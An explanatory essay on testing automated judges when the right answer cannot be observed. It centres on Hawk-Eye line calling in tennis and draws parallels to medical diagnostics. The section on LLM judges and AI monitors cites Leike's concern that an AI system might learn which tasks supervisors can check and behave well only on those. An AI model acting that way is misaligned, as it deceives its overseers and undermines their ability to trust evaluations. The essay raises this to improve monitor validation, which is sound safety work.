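# Validating automated judgements when the right answer is hard to observe: from ball tracking to AI monitors

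## The problem: testing a judge when nobody can see the right answer

An automated judge is any system that issues a verdict on a case, such as that a tennis ball landed out or that an AI program did something its operators had forbidden. Validating a judge means finding out how often its verdicts are right. The obvious method is to compare a batch of verdicts with the right answers. This works well enough for a coin-sorting machine, because a person can check each coin by looking at it. The method breaks down when nobody present can see the right answer, which is often why people use a machine in the first place. Tennis ran into this problem early, with the seemingly simple question of whether a ball landed in or out.

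### What happens when a ball lands

According to Tennis Australia's *Playing Tennis*, a ball that touches a line counts as touching the court inside that line. A ball that touches only the outer edge of the line is therefore in.

The International Tennis Federation (ITF), which governs the sport worldwide, puts the contact between ball and court at under 0.01 seconds in *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), its manual for testing machines that call the lines. A magazine article, *How long is a tennis ball actually on the court surface?*, reports 4.6 to 5.4 milliseconds from film shot at 10,000 frames a second. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) analysed match records in which shots other than serves averaged 83 km/h. At that speed, a ball would travel about 11 cm in 5 milliseconds if the court didn't slow it, which is more than the ball's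 width of just under 7 cm.

The ball also changes shape when it bounces. The harder it comes down, the more its underside flattens and the larger the patch that touches the ground, so the speed of the landing can decide whether the ball reaches the line, as the ITF manual points out. A ball without spin that arrives at less than about 20 degrees to the surface slides through the entire bounce, according to the physicist Rod Cross (2008) in *Tennis physics, anyone?* A steeper ball slides at first, then its underside stops and grips the court while the top keeps turning, and just before take-off it slips backwards. *Physics of Bounce* (Cross, 2014) shows the trace of a fast rubber ball on a chalked blackboard. The ball wiped the chalk away where it slid, then left chalk behind where it only rolled.

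So the ball lands on a patch of court that grows, moves and shrinks within a few thousandths of a second, and under the rule it touches the line if any part of that patch met the line at any moment. To turn this into a number, the ITF measures from the part of the ball's contact that was furthest in or, for a ball that landed out, from the part closest to the line's outside edge. The rule still does not specify how light a touch counts, or whether a stray wisp of felt is part of the ball. Measurement specialists call this definitional uncertainty, which NPL India, the Indian national measurement laboratory, defines as the uncertainty that comes from the finite detail in the definition of the thing measured. It is presumably tiny in tennis, but it can be most of the problem in other judgements.

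Nor does the mark on the ground settle the matter. On clay, particles that the ball never touched can move because their neighbours moved, and the mark comes out larger than the true contact area. On a hard court the pressure may not be high enough to leave a mark until some time after first contact, and the mark comes out smaller. (Players and officials on clay have had reason to quarrel about this.)

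The ground truth is the fact that a judgement is about, such as whether the ball touched the line, whether or not anyone can observe it. The reference standard is the best available measurement or verdict, which testers use in place of the ground truth. The term "reference standard" comes from medicine, where people who evaluate diagnostic tests have faced this problem for decades. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting such evaluations (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), reserves "gold standard" for a reference standard that makes no errors.

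Almog and colleagues wanted to know how often human officials were wrong, so they needed the true position of every bounce. They used the readings of Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the bounce from several cameras. Its makers report an average error of 3.6 mm, and the researchers chose, like the men's professional tour, to treat its readings "as if they are the ground truth". This is harmless for a ball that landed 50 mm out, but 2 mm is less than the average error, so treating the reading as the truth for a ball that close to the line is a convention.

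### Right almost everywhere

An overall accuracy figure can mean little, because accuracy depends on which balls are counted. The same records cover 474,097 bounces in 698 men's singles matches. Only 3.55% of the bounces fell within 100 mm of a line, and 0.70% within 20 mm. A judge that was perfect on every ball more than 20 mm from a line and tossed a coin for the rest would be right on 99.65% of all bounces. It would be right on about 90% of the balls within 100 mm and on half of those within 20 mm.

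A tester who drew 1,000 bounces at random would find about seven that could reveal this judge's errors, and would probably see it get three or four of them wrong. Testers can get more close balls by producing them on purpose, as ITF examiners do with a ball cannon a few metres from the line. The examiners want at least ten bounces within 100 mm of the line's outside edge at each of five or more places on the court.

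Close calls are hard to grade as well as rare. To grade a call on a ball 2 mm from the edge, the examiner needs a reliable measurement much finer than 2 mm. The ITF requires its top class of system to call 100% of balls within 100 mm correctly, but it doesn't count a discrepancy of up to 5 mm as a mistake. When auditors check match recordings, they mark a call as incorrect only if it was clearly wrong. Both rules are reasonable, since a system shouldn't fail because of a measurement that might itself be off, but they make it hard to test the closest calls, which are the ones players will argue about. The average match in the records of Almog and colleagues had about 680 bounces, of which roughly five fell within 20 mm of a line. If those were spread evenly, a little more than one bounce per match landed within 5 mm. The examiner can still measure how far the system's reading on such a ball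 is from the camera's, but can't judge with any confidence whether "in" or "out" was right.

### Counting mistakes

Accuracy counts two mistakes together, calling a good ball out and calling a bad ball in, though people usually care about them separately. In this invented example, a judge rules on 1,000 balls and we know the right call for each.

| | Ball truly out | Ball truly in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
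| Judge calls "out" | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Judge calls "in" | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Here "out" is the positive verdict, the one the judge is there to detect. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the judge marks positive, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it marks negative, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 10%.

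The share of "out" calls that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of balls that are actually out. In the table, 90 of the 135 "out" calls are correct, or two in three. If only 10 balls in 1,000 were out, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 9 correct "out" calls and 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its "out" calls would be correct.

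A judge's sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cases used to test it. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that both rates vary with the setting and with the kind of patient who comes for the test. For instance, a doctor may learn little about a test's performance in the clinic from a study whose only negative cases are healthy people. The coin-tossing line judge's rates likewise depend on how many close balls the tester includes.

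This arithmetic assumes that the columns of the table hold the truth. In practice they hold the reference standard, and its errors distort the score. Suppose that a flawless judge rules on the same 1,000 balls, and that the reference standard misreads 5% of the balls that were out and 5% of those that were in. The reference will label 140 balls as out, of which 95 were out and 45 were in. The flawless judge agrees on only the 95, so its measured sensitivity is 68%, even though its 45 supposed misses were all correct calls. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a guide for studies of medical tests, warns that a study can score a correct diagnosis as false in this way. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* notes that errors in the reference can also inflate a score. For example, a judge that made exactly the same 50 mistakes as the reference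 would score 100%.

Whether mistakes coincide depends a lot on whether they are random or systematic. Random error varies from case to case, while systematic error goes in the same direction each time. For example, a camera that has shifted on its mount might make the system record every ball 3 mm beyond where it landed. An average error of 3.6 mm could come from either kind of error or both. Repeating a measurement reveals random error because the answers differ, but it doesn't reveal systematic error because the machine gives the same wrong answer each time.

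This is also why reliability guarantees less than it seems to. The ITF manual covers two senses of the word. A system should run for an average of at least 80 hours between failures, and the application form separately asks whether it makes the same decision when given the same input. A system could do well on both and still be 3 mm out on every ball.

The last term, construct validity, comes from psychological testing. A system has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. An official who inspects a clay mark carefully, and would give the same verdict tomorrow, has measured the mark. But the official may not have measured the ball's contact with the court, and inspecting the mark more carefully will not settle whether they have.

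### Four substitutes for the ground truth

Testers in sport, medicine and AI use four basic approaches when they can't observe the right answer, and they often combine them. Medicine has the most variants. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on how to evaluate a test when the gold standard is missing for some patients or does not exist.

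The most natural substitute is a better instrument. The ITF measures the true impact to the nearest millimetre with calibrated high-speed video and judges the line-calling system against that measurement. This assumes that the instrument's errors are small compared with the ones it is meant to catch, and that the two do not run in the same direction. Better instruments also tend to be expensive or awkward, so testers use them on only some cases. Doctors do not order an invasive procedure for every patient who seems well, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe the bias that results when a study counts only patients who had the procedure. In tennis, the high-speed camera films one short stretch of line while a cannon fires balls at it, so testers have to infer how the system will perform in a doubles rally.

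Another way is to plant the answer, by making a case so that the tester knows what is true of it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from when chat assistants were new, the AI researcher Jan Leike recommended a version of this for answers that are hard for people to check. The tester takes a real question and a real answer, and introduces a subtle flaw into the answer. Each evaluator is randomly shown either the original or the flawed version, never both, and the tester checks whether they find the flaw, with and without an AI system's help. The tester doesn't need to know whether the original was perfect, only that the altered version is worse. Using planted cases means assuming that whatever makes natural cases hard also makes artificial ones hard. A member of Leike's audience objected that evaluators might learn to spot signs of tampering, which is a different skill from spotting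 errors. Leike agreed that this could be difficult to rule out.

Testers can also ask experts. Medical researchers convene a panel to settle each patient's diagnosis and then score the new test against the panel's answers. This assumes that the experts are right on the disputed cases, not just the easy ones. It also works only for questions that some expert can answer, a limit that Leike raised against a similar proposal for AI. If the machine is more accurate than the panel, some of its correct answers will be counted as errors.

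The remaining substitute is latent class analysis, which can sometimes work out how good each of several imperfect judges is from the pattern of their agreements, without any known right answers. ("Latent" means that the true class of each case is hidden.) Three judges who each answer yes or no can produce eight combinations of answers. The frequencies of those combinations must add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each judge, and the base rate. Seven equations in seven unknowns can usually be solved, provided that the judges do better than chance.

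The count of seven depends on assuming that, among cases with the same right answer, one judge's mistake does not change the chance that another will make it too. This assumption fails when judges learned from the same examples or find the same cases confusing, and their shared mistakes then look like accuracy. Statisticians have built models that allow for such dependence. But Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models with different assumptions about the dependence can each fit the data well and still give different sensitivities and specificities, so the data alone are not enough to choose between them.

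### When the judge is a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. An LLM judge is an LLM used to grade or classify another model's output, for instance by deciding which of two answers is better. A monitor is an automated judge that watches what an AI system does, or the reasoning it writes as it works, and flags suspected misbehaviour. People use both for much the same reasons that tennis uses cameras. There is too much to watch, it happens too fast, and human checkers can't reliably assess some of it.

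According to Leike, a good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, and have some ground truth to score against. Tasks that meet the first two criteria tend to lack a ground truth. His example was a model that writes an entire code base, which may contain many subtle bugs that no reviewer will find.

He also saw a partial way out, because checking a reported bug is often easier than finding one. If a second model flags a line of code and gives an input that should make it fail, a programmer can run the input and see. This helps only with false alarms, which people can identify and count by checking the flags. When the judge misses a bug, there is no flag to check, and the code looks exactly like code that has no bugs. The flags alone are therefore not enough to measure sensitivity, which also requires a count of the bugs that nobody noticed.

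Automated judgements of AI systems are harder to validate than ball tracking in tennis, for two reasons. First, definitional uncertainty is negligible for a ball and a line but large for a word like "misbehaviour" or "helpful", where two careful people may disagree even with the whole record in front of them. Second, an AI system may respond to being checked, while a ball does not respond to the cameras. Leike worried that an AI system might come to understand better than its supervisors which tasks they could check, and behave well only on those. Testing it on those tasks would then provide little evidence about its behaviour on the others.

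## Ball tracking becomes an official, 2001 to 2007

Tennis had the easier problem, but it still took about five years to go from showing ball tracking on television to letting it overrule an official. Paul Hawkins, an amateur cricketer with a doctorate in artificial intelligence, developed the system, Hawk-Eye, at Roke Manor Research, an English engineering company then owned by Siemens. He started from the company's research on tracking missiles, according to *Hawk Eye*, an article in an electronics magazine (Tester, 2004). The company, now called Roke, says the system debuted at a cricket match between England and Pakistan in 2001. Tennis broadcasters adopted it in 2002 (Scientific American, *Working Knowledge*, 2007).

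### From camera images to a mark on the court

A single camera shows the direction of a ball but not its distance, so Hawk-Eye uses several.

Before a tournament, technicians fix the cameras in place and calibrate them by working out exactly where each one is and which way it points. Connolly's *Order in the court* describes how they measure every line, check the surface for undulations with a laser, and set out more than 70 balls at known positions to match the cameras' views to one another. A calibration mistake causes systematic error. If a camera 30 m from the line turned on its mount by a hundredth of a degree, its aim would shift by about 5 mm. The painted lines are another source of error, because the system compares the bounce with the line on a map of the court. The Conversation's *A Hawk-Eye for detail* criticises this method because it demands far more accuracy than measuring the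 bounce directly against the paint.

During play, the software looks for the ball in each frame from each camera and marks its centre. In *You cannot be serious!*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2008) summarise a 2003 engineering paper on an early tennis version, which apparently used ordinary broadcast cameras. A fast ball could show up as a "sausage-shaped streak", and a ball filmed from a distance might cover only two pixels. Shadows, floodlights and a moving crowd make the ball's outline harder to find. If the software misses the shaded side of a ball, it will put the centre too far towards the bright side.

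The ball's position in one camera's image gives a line from that camera along which the ball must lie. A second camera gives a second line, and triangulation locates the ball where the two cross. In practice, both lines are slightly off and pass close to each other without meeting, so the software estimates the point that fits them best. More cameras improve this estimate, and Connolly says that at least three normally have the ball in view. The cameras need to take their pictures at the same moment, because a ball moving at 50 metres a second travels 5 mm in a ten-thousandth of a second.

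Repeating this for every frame gives a series of positions, and the software fits a smooth curve through them. The curve reduces random error, since a position that is too high tends to cancel one that is too low. The software also extends the curve down to the court, because the cameras usually miss the bounce. Popular Science (2006) reported that the ten cameras on each main court at that year's US Open took 50 frames a second. At that rate, a ball travelling at 160 km/h moves almost 90 cm between frames, and if the cameras all fire together, a bounce of 5 milliseconds falls between frames about three times in four. Extending the curve magnifies small errors in height. For a ball coming down at 15 degrees, a curve that is 1 mm too high puts the landing almost 4 mm too far along.

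The path after the bounce also helps if it is long enough. In a half-volley, the player hits the ball just after it lands, so the 2003 version often had too little upward path to use. It then used an estimate based on the incoming path.

The curve describes the centre of the ball, but the rule is about the part that touches the ground. So the software calculates a contact area from the ball's speed, its angle and the type of surface, allowing for how much the ball will flatten. A lob gets a rounder mark and a hard, flat shot gets a longer one. Machar Reid, head of innovation at Tennis Australia, told Connolly that "you have to infer" this footprint. If a ball skids further than the formula predicts, the calculated mark will be wrong even if the tracked path is correct.

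Finally, the software draws the ball, the mark and the line. This step adds no new measurements, although the result looks a lot like a replay.

### A graphic with no authority

In 2004 Tester repeated a claim that Hawk-Eye's positions were never off by more than 5 mm, and thought that broadcasters could now prove an umpire right or wrong "with virtually no error". The ITF had not endorsed the system, and gave cost as one reason.

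Tennis had also used line-calling machines before Hawk-Eye. Wimbledon had used Cyclops since 1980, but only on the service line. A more ambitious system called TEL, with equipment in trenches, did badly. The New York Sun's *Instant Replay a Success At Last After Rocky Year* describes how it beeped at knee braces and at one player's racket, and how rain got into the trenches at the 1993 Australian Open and made a court bubble up. The article's source, Snyder, who remembered TEL fondly, thought its backers had rushed it. Hawk-Eye, by contrast, went through public debate, then television, then trials at tournaments. The television years were a bit like a public trial, but nobody tallied the system's results.

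Accounts of how ball tracking became official in tennis usually credit one match, Serena Williams's loss to Jennifer Capriati in a US Open quarter-final on 8 September 2004. Sports Illustrated's *The history of tennis umpiring* (2015) counts four obviously wrong calls against Williams in the deciding set, including the chair umpire's overrule on a ball well inside the line. Viewers at home could see Hawk-Eye's reconstruction of the shots, but the officials had no access to it. John McEnroe, who was commentating, said "Hawk-Eye please." The tournament apologised to Williams and kept the umpire out of the chair for the rest of the event, according to Tennis Majors' *March 6, 2006*.

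Officials were already preparing. The ITF's *Line Calling* (2021), a short history of the technology, dates the first protocol for testing such systems to November 2003. ITF examiners had tried out the first candidate, Auto-Ref, in August 2004, during the qualifying rounds of the same US Open. The match made the work more urgent and led to a task force of officials, broadcasters and players.

The match was also an odd argument for a system that used ten synchronised cameras to measure in millimetres, because an ordinary slow-motion replay would show that a ball had landed well inside the line. But once the system could be used to overturn calls that bad, players would also use it on balls too close for a replay to settle, so its accuracy on those had to be tested.

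### The tests of 2004 and 2005

The ITF set up three phases of testing. The first is an accuracy test under laboratory conditions, along with a demonstration. The second is a shadow test, in which the system runs at a tournament but the on-court officials do not use its calls. If that goes well, officials use the system for real decisions in a live test. A shadow test can reveal breakdowns and problems with sunlight or crowds without affecting matches. But it does not show whether the machine or a line judge was right when they disagree, so the examiners measure accuracy again in both later phases.

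Examiners tested Hawk-Eye in a laboratory test in Hampshire in December 2004. They placed a high-speed camera about 1 cm above the ground at four locations around a court and fired balls at the nearby line. The camera took 2,000 pictures a second, or about ten per bounce. Each picture covered an area half a metre across, at about 1 mm per pixel. At two locations, a compressed-air cannon angled at about 30 degrees fired balls without spin at 30 to 40 metres a second. At the other two, a machine with a pair of wheels sent balls over the net at 40 or 50 metres a second from a height of about 2 m, more like a serve.

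The ITF put the uncertainty in its own readings at ±0.9 mm, which is small enough to detect an error of 5 mm but too large to decide whether a ball half a millimetre from the edge of the line was in or out. According to the 2020 edition of the ITF manual, examiners use the mark on the court only to choose which bounces to analyse.

Hawk-Eye did badly in the next round of tests, which the ITF ran in New York in July 2005, and the United States Tennis Association (USTA), which runs the US Open, decided not to use it that year. TV Technology's *Calling It As They See It* (2005), citing the technical manager Stuart Miller, gives three reasons: the system had not stayed within the margin of error for any reading, had not made the correct call, and had not given consistent readings for individual lines. Reuters (2005) published a slightly different account from a source close to the testing, who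 said that neither Hawk-Eye nor Auto-Ref was accurate enough on balls within 5 mm of the lines.

Collins and Evans copied out the pass criteria that the ITF had on its website by early 2008. They may differ from the ones in force in 2005, but they line up well with Miller's three complaints:

- No single reading could be more than 10 mm from the true position.
- The readings on any one line could be off by no more than 5 mm on average.
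- Every call had to be right on balls that landed between 100 mm inside the line and 50 mm outside it, "with a tolerance of ± 5 mm".

A fourth criterion covered balls that cross the line legally from outside to inside.

Collins and Evans asked how every call could be right if there was a tolerance. An ITF spokesman explained that a wrong call was acceptable if the ball landed within 5 mm of the line's outside edge and the system's reading was within 10 mm of where it actually landed. For example, if a ball lands 4 mm out and the system reads it as 2 mm in, the wrong call is acceptable because the reading is only 6 mm off. A reading of 8 mm in would be unacceptable because it is 12 mm off. Under these rules, a few wrong calls on balls within 5 mm of the edge would not have been enough to fail Hawk-Eye, so either the 2005 rules were stricter or Reuters' source was imprecise.

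The spokesman also said that the full evaluation used at least 80 shots, and normally 100 to 120. Around 10% of them landed within 5 mm of the line, so only about eight to twelve shots tested this crucial zone. The whole sample was also small. A system that broke the rules on 3% of balls would have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 100 balls without a fault.

On 14 October 2005, less than three months after the New York failure, the ITF announced that Hawk-Eye had met the standards set by a committee from the ITF and the men's and women's professional tours, the ATP and WTA. Sports Illustrated reports that the ITF, the ATP and the USTA had worked with the company to develop the system, but does not say what they changed. The ITF's own history covers the December 2004 test and the approval but omits the failure. By the following autumn, Popular Science was telling readers that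 the trials had honed Hawk-Eye to make its calls "with zero errors", but the rules the ITF was publishing by 2008 allowed for errors.

### 2.2, 2.6 or 3.6 mm

Three different figures for Hawk-Eye's average error are in circulation, and all of them lead back to the company.

The earliest figure for Hawk-Eye's average error seems to be 3.6 mm, which Collins and Evans found on the company's website in early 2008. Luke Aggas, its director of operations, repeated the figure around 2012 in a video, the Australian Academy of Science's *Tracking tennis balls with Hawk-Eye*. He said the ITF required an average error below 5 mm and presented 3.6 mm as the system's test result. The second figure, 2.6 mm, comes from Hawk-Eye's *Electronic Line Calling Technology*, an undated brochure written when more than 80 tournaments a year used the system. The company says the figure came from a comparison with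 a high-speed camera "during ITF testing in 2006", although the ITF had announced its approval in October 2005. Connolly gives the third, 2.2 mm, in a magazine article written after Sony bought the company. He calls it Hawk-Eye's "self-confessed" average and does not mention a test.

The lowest figure may reflect better equipment. Connolly cites 340 frames a second for some of the company's newer cameras, against the 50 that Popular Science reported in 2006, and Aggas told Sports Illustrated in 2015 that better cameras had improved accuracy. The other two figures are harder to reconcile because the company linked both to ITF testing. The ITF tested the system more than once, so the figures could come from different rounds. They could also come from different mixes of shots, since an average over slow, steep balls may differ from one over fast serves. It is impossible to tell without the reading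 for each bounce.

All three figures are below the 5 mm limit, so the differences between them hardly matter for passing the test. It matters more that they are averages. Roke's website describes the system as "accurate to within 3.6 millimetres", which presents an average as a maximum. Some errors are larger, and the ITF's published criteria allowed an error of up to 10 mm on a single ball, far more than the margin on the closest calls.

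### Two challenges a set

Hawk-Eye was first used for officiating in late 2005, at a tournament for former champions at the Royal Albert Hall in London, and then in January 2006 at the Hopman Cup, an ITF team event. On 6 March 2006 the USTA and the two tours announced that the Miami tournament would use it later that month, under a new rule that gave each player two challenges to line calls per set. A player lost a challenge only if it was wrong. Each player got one more if the set reached a tiebreak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An Aye for an Eye*.

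When a player challenged a call, a review official in a booth checked the data, and the graphic appeared on the stadium screen. The verdict was final. Collins and Evans recount a 2007 match in Dubai in which Mikhail Youzhny challenged an "out" call on his own shot against Rafael Nadal, and Hawk-Eye's graphic showed the ball touching the line. Nadal pointed to a mark on the court outside the line. The umpire agreed with him, and Youzhny also thought the ball was out, but Hawk-Eye's verdict decided the point.

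Jamea Jackson made the first challenge in Miami. "I was first, and I was wrong," she said in the Los Angeles Times' *Tennis Goes to the Tape*. The US Open adopted the system that summer, and the Australian Open and Wimbledon followed in 2007.

The rule made the machine easier to accept. Line judges kept their jobs and called every ball, and the machine was used only when a player challenged a call. Because wrong challenges counted against a limit, players had a reason to save their challenges for calls they doubted. They also had less reason to shout at the umpire, who could no longer change the outcome. The Washington Times (2007) reported that a polite wave of the hand had replaced the arguments. Aggas observed that even players who lost a challenge tended to relax afterwards.

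Officials had been nervous too, mainly about being shown up. The Miami results helped them, because players won only 53 of their 161 challenges.

And crowds enjoyed it. Aggas told Sports Illustrated that the operators could have an answer within half a second, but that checking it and preparing the video took at least five, while the crowd waited and cheered. The Independent's *Jury still out on Hawk-Eye after first court case* reports that Hawkins had already moved the word "in" or "out" to the end of the graphic for suspense. The British player Tim Henman wanted to "milk it a bit more".

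The system could create suspense and end arguments without its verdicts being right. Even one with twice the average error would have done both equally well. The rule also meant that the system judged unusually hard balls, the ones that a player and an official had already disagreed about. These tend to be close to the line, where the ITF's tests included the fewest shots and allowed the most error.

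### What people want from a robot referee

In *Sporting Chances*, Jones and Levy (2018) look at American football, baseball, golf and tennis to ask why automated officials have met such strong resistance, even though the rules are settled, everybody claims to value accuracy, and nobody thinks officials are infallible. They argue that people value imperfect, human enforcement for its own sake. They call this the "sporting chance" and divide it into six values: drama, adversity, custom, integrity, humanity and dignity.

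Their clearest example of integrity is golf, where players report their own fouls. Jones said in Popular Science's *Before trying robot judges, let's learn from robot referees* that video review during play would take away the honesty that defines a golfer. Bad calls also supply some of the drama and adversity that fans come to watch.

The challenge rule fits this account well. It added drama and kept the officials on court, but a player who had lost both challenges could not contest the next bad call. Larry Scott, who ran the WTA, said at the launch that the aim was accurate calls "without losing the human element of officials on the court". Hawkins told Scientific American in 2007 that Hawk-Eye could call every shot with a few adjustments, but that nobody was asking for this because they feared it would make the game "too sterile", and he agreed with them.

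Four case studies can suggest which values matter, but not how much. Money surely mattered too. Running Hawk-Eye cost $40,000 to $50,000 per court per week in 2007, though stadium owners could offset this with sponsors such as Canon and Sony. Roger Federer called the system "a pure waste of money" before its first season.

Reid, looking back, told Connolly that players trusted Hawk-Eye because it had been around long enough to prove reliable and because it was not biased against anyone. Both are good reasons to accept a referee, but both could also apply to a machine with a systematic error. In 2007 the tennis writer Perrotta, in *Despite Doubters, Hawk-Eye Proves Its Worth*, acknowledged that a fatal flaw might be discovered in ten years or so, and recommended using the system until then.

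## The critics' case, 2008 to 2019: hidden error and the purpose of review

Wimbledon first used Hawk-Eye to officiate in 2007. In the men's final on 8 July, with the score at 30–30 in the third game of the fourth set, Rafael Nadal hit a deep shot against Roger Federer. Perrotta reports that almost everyone saw it land long, including both players and the chair umpire. The officials called it out, Nadal challenged, and Hawk-Eye's graphic showed the ball touching the line by 1 mm. That gave Nadal a chance to break Federer's serve, and he took it. Federer asked the umpire to turn the system off and complained that it was killing him. He won the match but was still unhappy about Hawk-Eye at that summer's US Open.

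Paul Hawkins couldn't defend the call straight away, because the cameras took more pictures than the system could store. In a document quoted by Collins and Evans, the company later said that it could not "prove conclusively" that the ball was 1 mm in, but that this was likely. Hawkins told Perrotta that the ball was almost certainly 1 mm in. Perrotta also gives the system's range as plus or minus 3 mm, and it is hard to see how both could be true. That range is also narrower than the average error of 3.6 mm given on the company's website.

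### An estimate that looks like a recording

The following summer, Collins and Evans of Cardiff University used the call as a main example in their paper. They thought Hawk-Eye was probably better than human officials in most circumstances, and they weren't trying to get rid of it. Lippe and Kerschbaumer (2008), in *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect*, quote Collins calling Hawk-Eye "a great machine".

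Collins and Evans complained that the graphic looks like a recording of the bounce, when it is a drawing of a calculation. They had met science professors who did not realise this. At the 2008 Australian Open, broadcasters did not show an ordinary replay when officials used Hawk-Eye, so viewers had nothing to compare the graphic with. Collins and Evans wanted the graphic to show the likely size of the error, perhaps as a dotted circle around the ball or a percentage. They also suggested a law requiring a "health warning" on every simulation. *We can be serious* (2008), the university's press release, proposed that commentators could explain the uncertainty to viewers.

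To work out how large the errors might be, Collins and Evans started with what they called "data points", the separate positions through which the software fits its curve. Two are enough for a straight line, but a curve needs more. Their best figure for the cameras was 120 frames a second, from a cricket website. At that rate, a 150 mph serve would travel about 56 cm between frames.

An estimate can still be good with a gap that wide, because a curve through many accurate points can locate a bounce much more precisely than the distance between them. Collins and Evans recognised that the only sure way to check was to compare Hawk-Eye's readings with a better measurement, such as very high-speed film, which required the test results.

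They could not get them. Collins recalls in The Conversation's *Out! Goal! The ball was in! But could Hawk-Eye get it wrong?* that when they telephoned the company, they learned that the information was private and lawyers were on call. They asked their university to back them in case they ended up in court. The ITF also refused to release details of its tests, according to Collins.

So Collins and Evans relied on public sources, such as the company's website and patent application, and published a list of 18 questions for others to pursue. They asked whether anyone had measured how Hawk-Eye's errors were distributed, and whether the errors were larger in the direction the ball was travelling. They also asked whether the ITF's tests included balls that a player hit almost immediately after the bounce, whether the virtual court could allow for a painted line that wasn't quite straight, and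 whether the system could report its uncertainty during a match.

### How sure is "1 mm in"?

Collins and Evans did not have the test results, so they made a rough calculation from the published average error of 3.6 mm. They assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with no systematic error. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the errors spread, is then about 1.25 times their average size, or 4.5 mm. About one reading in 20 would be more than 9 mm off, and about one in 100 more than 11.7 mm off.

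The same assumptions give the chance that a close call was right. If Hawk-Eye shows a ball 1 mm in, the ball was out only if the system placed it more than 1 mm too far in. One millimetre is 0.22 standard deviations, and 59% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the chance that the ball was in is 59%. For a ball shown *d* mm in, the chance is Φ(*d*/4.5), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below the point *z* standard deviations above the mean. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for the lower average error of 2.2 mm that the company later claimed.

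| Margin shown | Chance the ball was in, if the average error is 3.6 mm | Chance the ball was in, if the average error is 2.2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 59% | 64% |
| 5 mm | 87% | 97% |
| 10 mm | 99% | over 99.9% |

So on these assumptions the ball in the Wimbledon final was only slightly more likely in than out. For 95% confidence that a ball shown 1 mm in was really in, the system's average error would have to be about half a millimetre.

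The calculation also assumes that the average error applies equally to every kind of shot, that it refers to distance across the line, and that nothing else is known about where the ball landed. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Collins and Evans suspected that the errors were largest in the direction of travel, which matters when a player drives the ball towards the baseline. If the average error for such shots were twice as large, the 59% would fall to 54%. A systematic error could matter more. If the system placed every ball 2 mm too far in, a ball shown 1 mm in would have only a 41% chance of being in.

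The officials had called Nadal's shot out, and their call may also help in estimating whether it was in. Suppose officials are one and a half times as likely to call a ball like this out when it is out as when it is in. Their call would then lower the chance that the ball was in to just under half. If officials usually call such balls out whether they are in or out, the call adds very little information.

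A list of individual test readings, sorted by type of shot, would replace most of these guesses. It would show whether the errors tend to go in one direction, how often they are large, and whether a fast drive is harder to place than a lob. The company probably has many such readings, since Hawk-Eye's *ELC How it Works* (2016) describes tests before the main draw at every event. But Collins, replying to a reader of his article in The Conversation, said that nobody had made the measurements needed to draw accurate error bars in all circumstances, and that making them would be a lot of work. In the article, he suggested showing something like a spinning coin when the ball was really close.

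Better data would not remove the definitional uncertainty, because the edge of a line painted on grass is not sharp to a millimetre. Collins and Evans concluded that at Wimbledon there is no such thing as "in by one millimeter". The uncertainty may have been as large as the margin that decided this point.

### The replies from Hawkins and the ITF

Hawkins dismissed the criticism as "poor journalism" in comments to Lippe and Kerschbaumer. In This Is Hampshire's *Keeping the hawkeye on the ball*, he said the researchers had never seen a test of the device and had no links with professional tennis, and suggested that a disagreement with him had motivated them. Collins denied this and said he had asked Hawkins for help, but Hawkins had declined.

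Hawkins also argued that Hawk-Eye was "sufficiently accurate". No system has zero error, and somebody has to decide the point. The human eye could be wrong by a couple of centimetres, he said, whereas the machine had no bias or lapses of concentration. This is a good argument for using Hawk-Eye, which Collins and Evans already accepted, but not for hiding the size of its errors.

He had a better point about the shape of the error distribution. Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis's Ball-Caller?* reports that the company said its errors were not normally distributed but did not say how they were distributed. The Cardiff researchers replied, in the magazine's paraphrase, that they had to use a normal distribution until the company told them more.

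The ITF's 10 mm limit on any single reading gives the company some support. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, about 2.7% of readings would exceed that limit, and a system would have only about a 7% chance of staying within it for 100 balls. Hawk-Eye passed, so it probably made fewer large errors than Collins and Evans assumed, at least in test conditions and if the 3.6 mm average applies to the same tests. Collins and Evans had allowed for this, noting that the physics might cap the errors.

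But a lack of large errors doesn't rescue another of Hawkins's claims, that Hawk-Eye had never made an incorrect call in testing. The ITF's figures imply that about ten balls per evaluation landed within 5 mm of the line's outside edge, or roughly one per millimetre if they were spread evenly on both sides. A reading that is 3.6 mm too far in produces a wrong call on any ball that landed less than 3.6 mm out, and a reading too far out does the same on the other side. With one ball per millimetre, an average error of 3.6 mm therefore produces an average of 3.6 wrong calls, whatever the shape of the distribution. The claim is believable if Hawkins was counting as the ITF did, since its rules forgave wrong calls on balls within 5 mm of the edge. A reader of a local newspaper would not have known that. (He was more careful with Lippe and Kerschbaumer, telling them that Hawk-Eye got a very high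 percentage of calls right, not every one.)

Hawkins also pointed out that the ITF's measurements were imperfect, because deciding exactly when contact begins is slightly subjective. The physics supports this, since the University of Sydney's *Hawk-Eye Footprints* describes a bounce in which the squashed ball spread backwards faster than it slid forwards during the first 0.1 milliseconds. The ITF's camera in the 2004 test took a picture every 0.5 milliseconds, so the examiners could miss this stage completely. But if the ITF was right to put its own uncertainty at ±0.9 mm, removing the random errors in its readings would lower the average only from 3.6 mm to about 3.5 mm.

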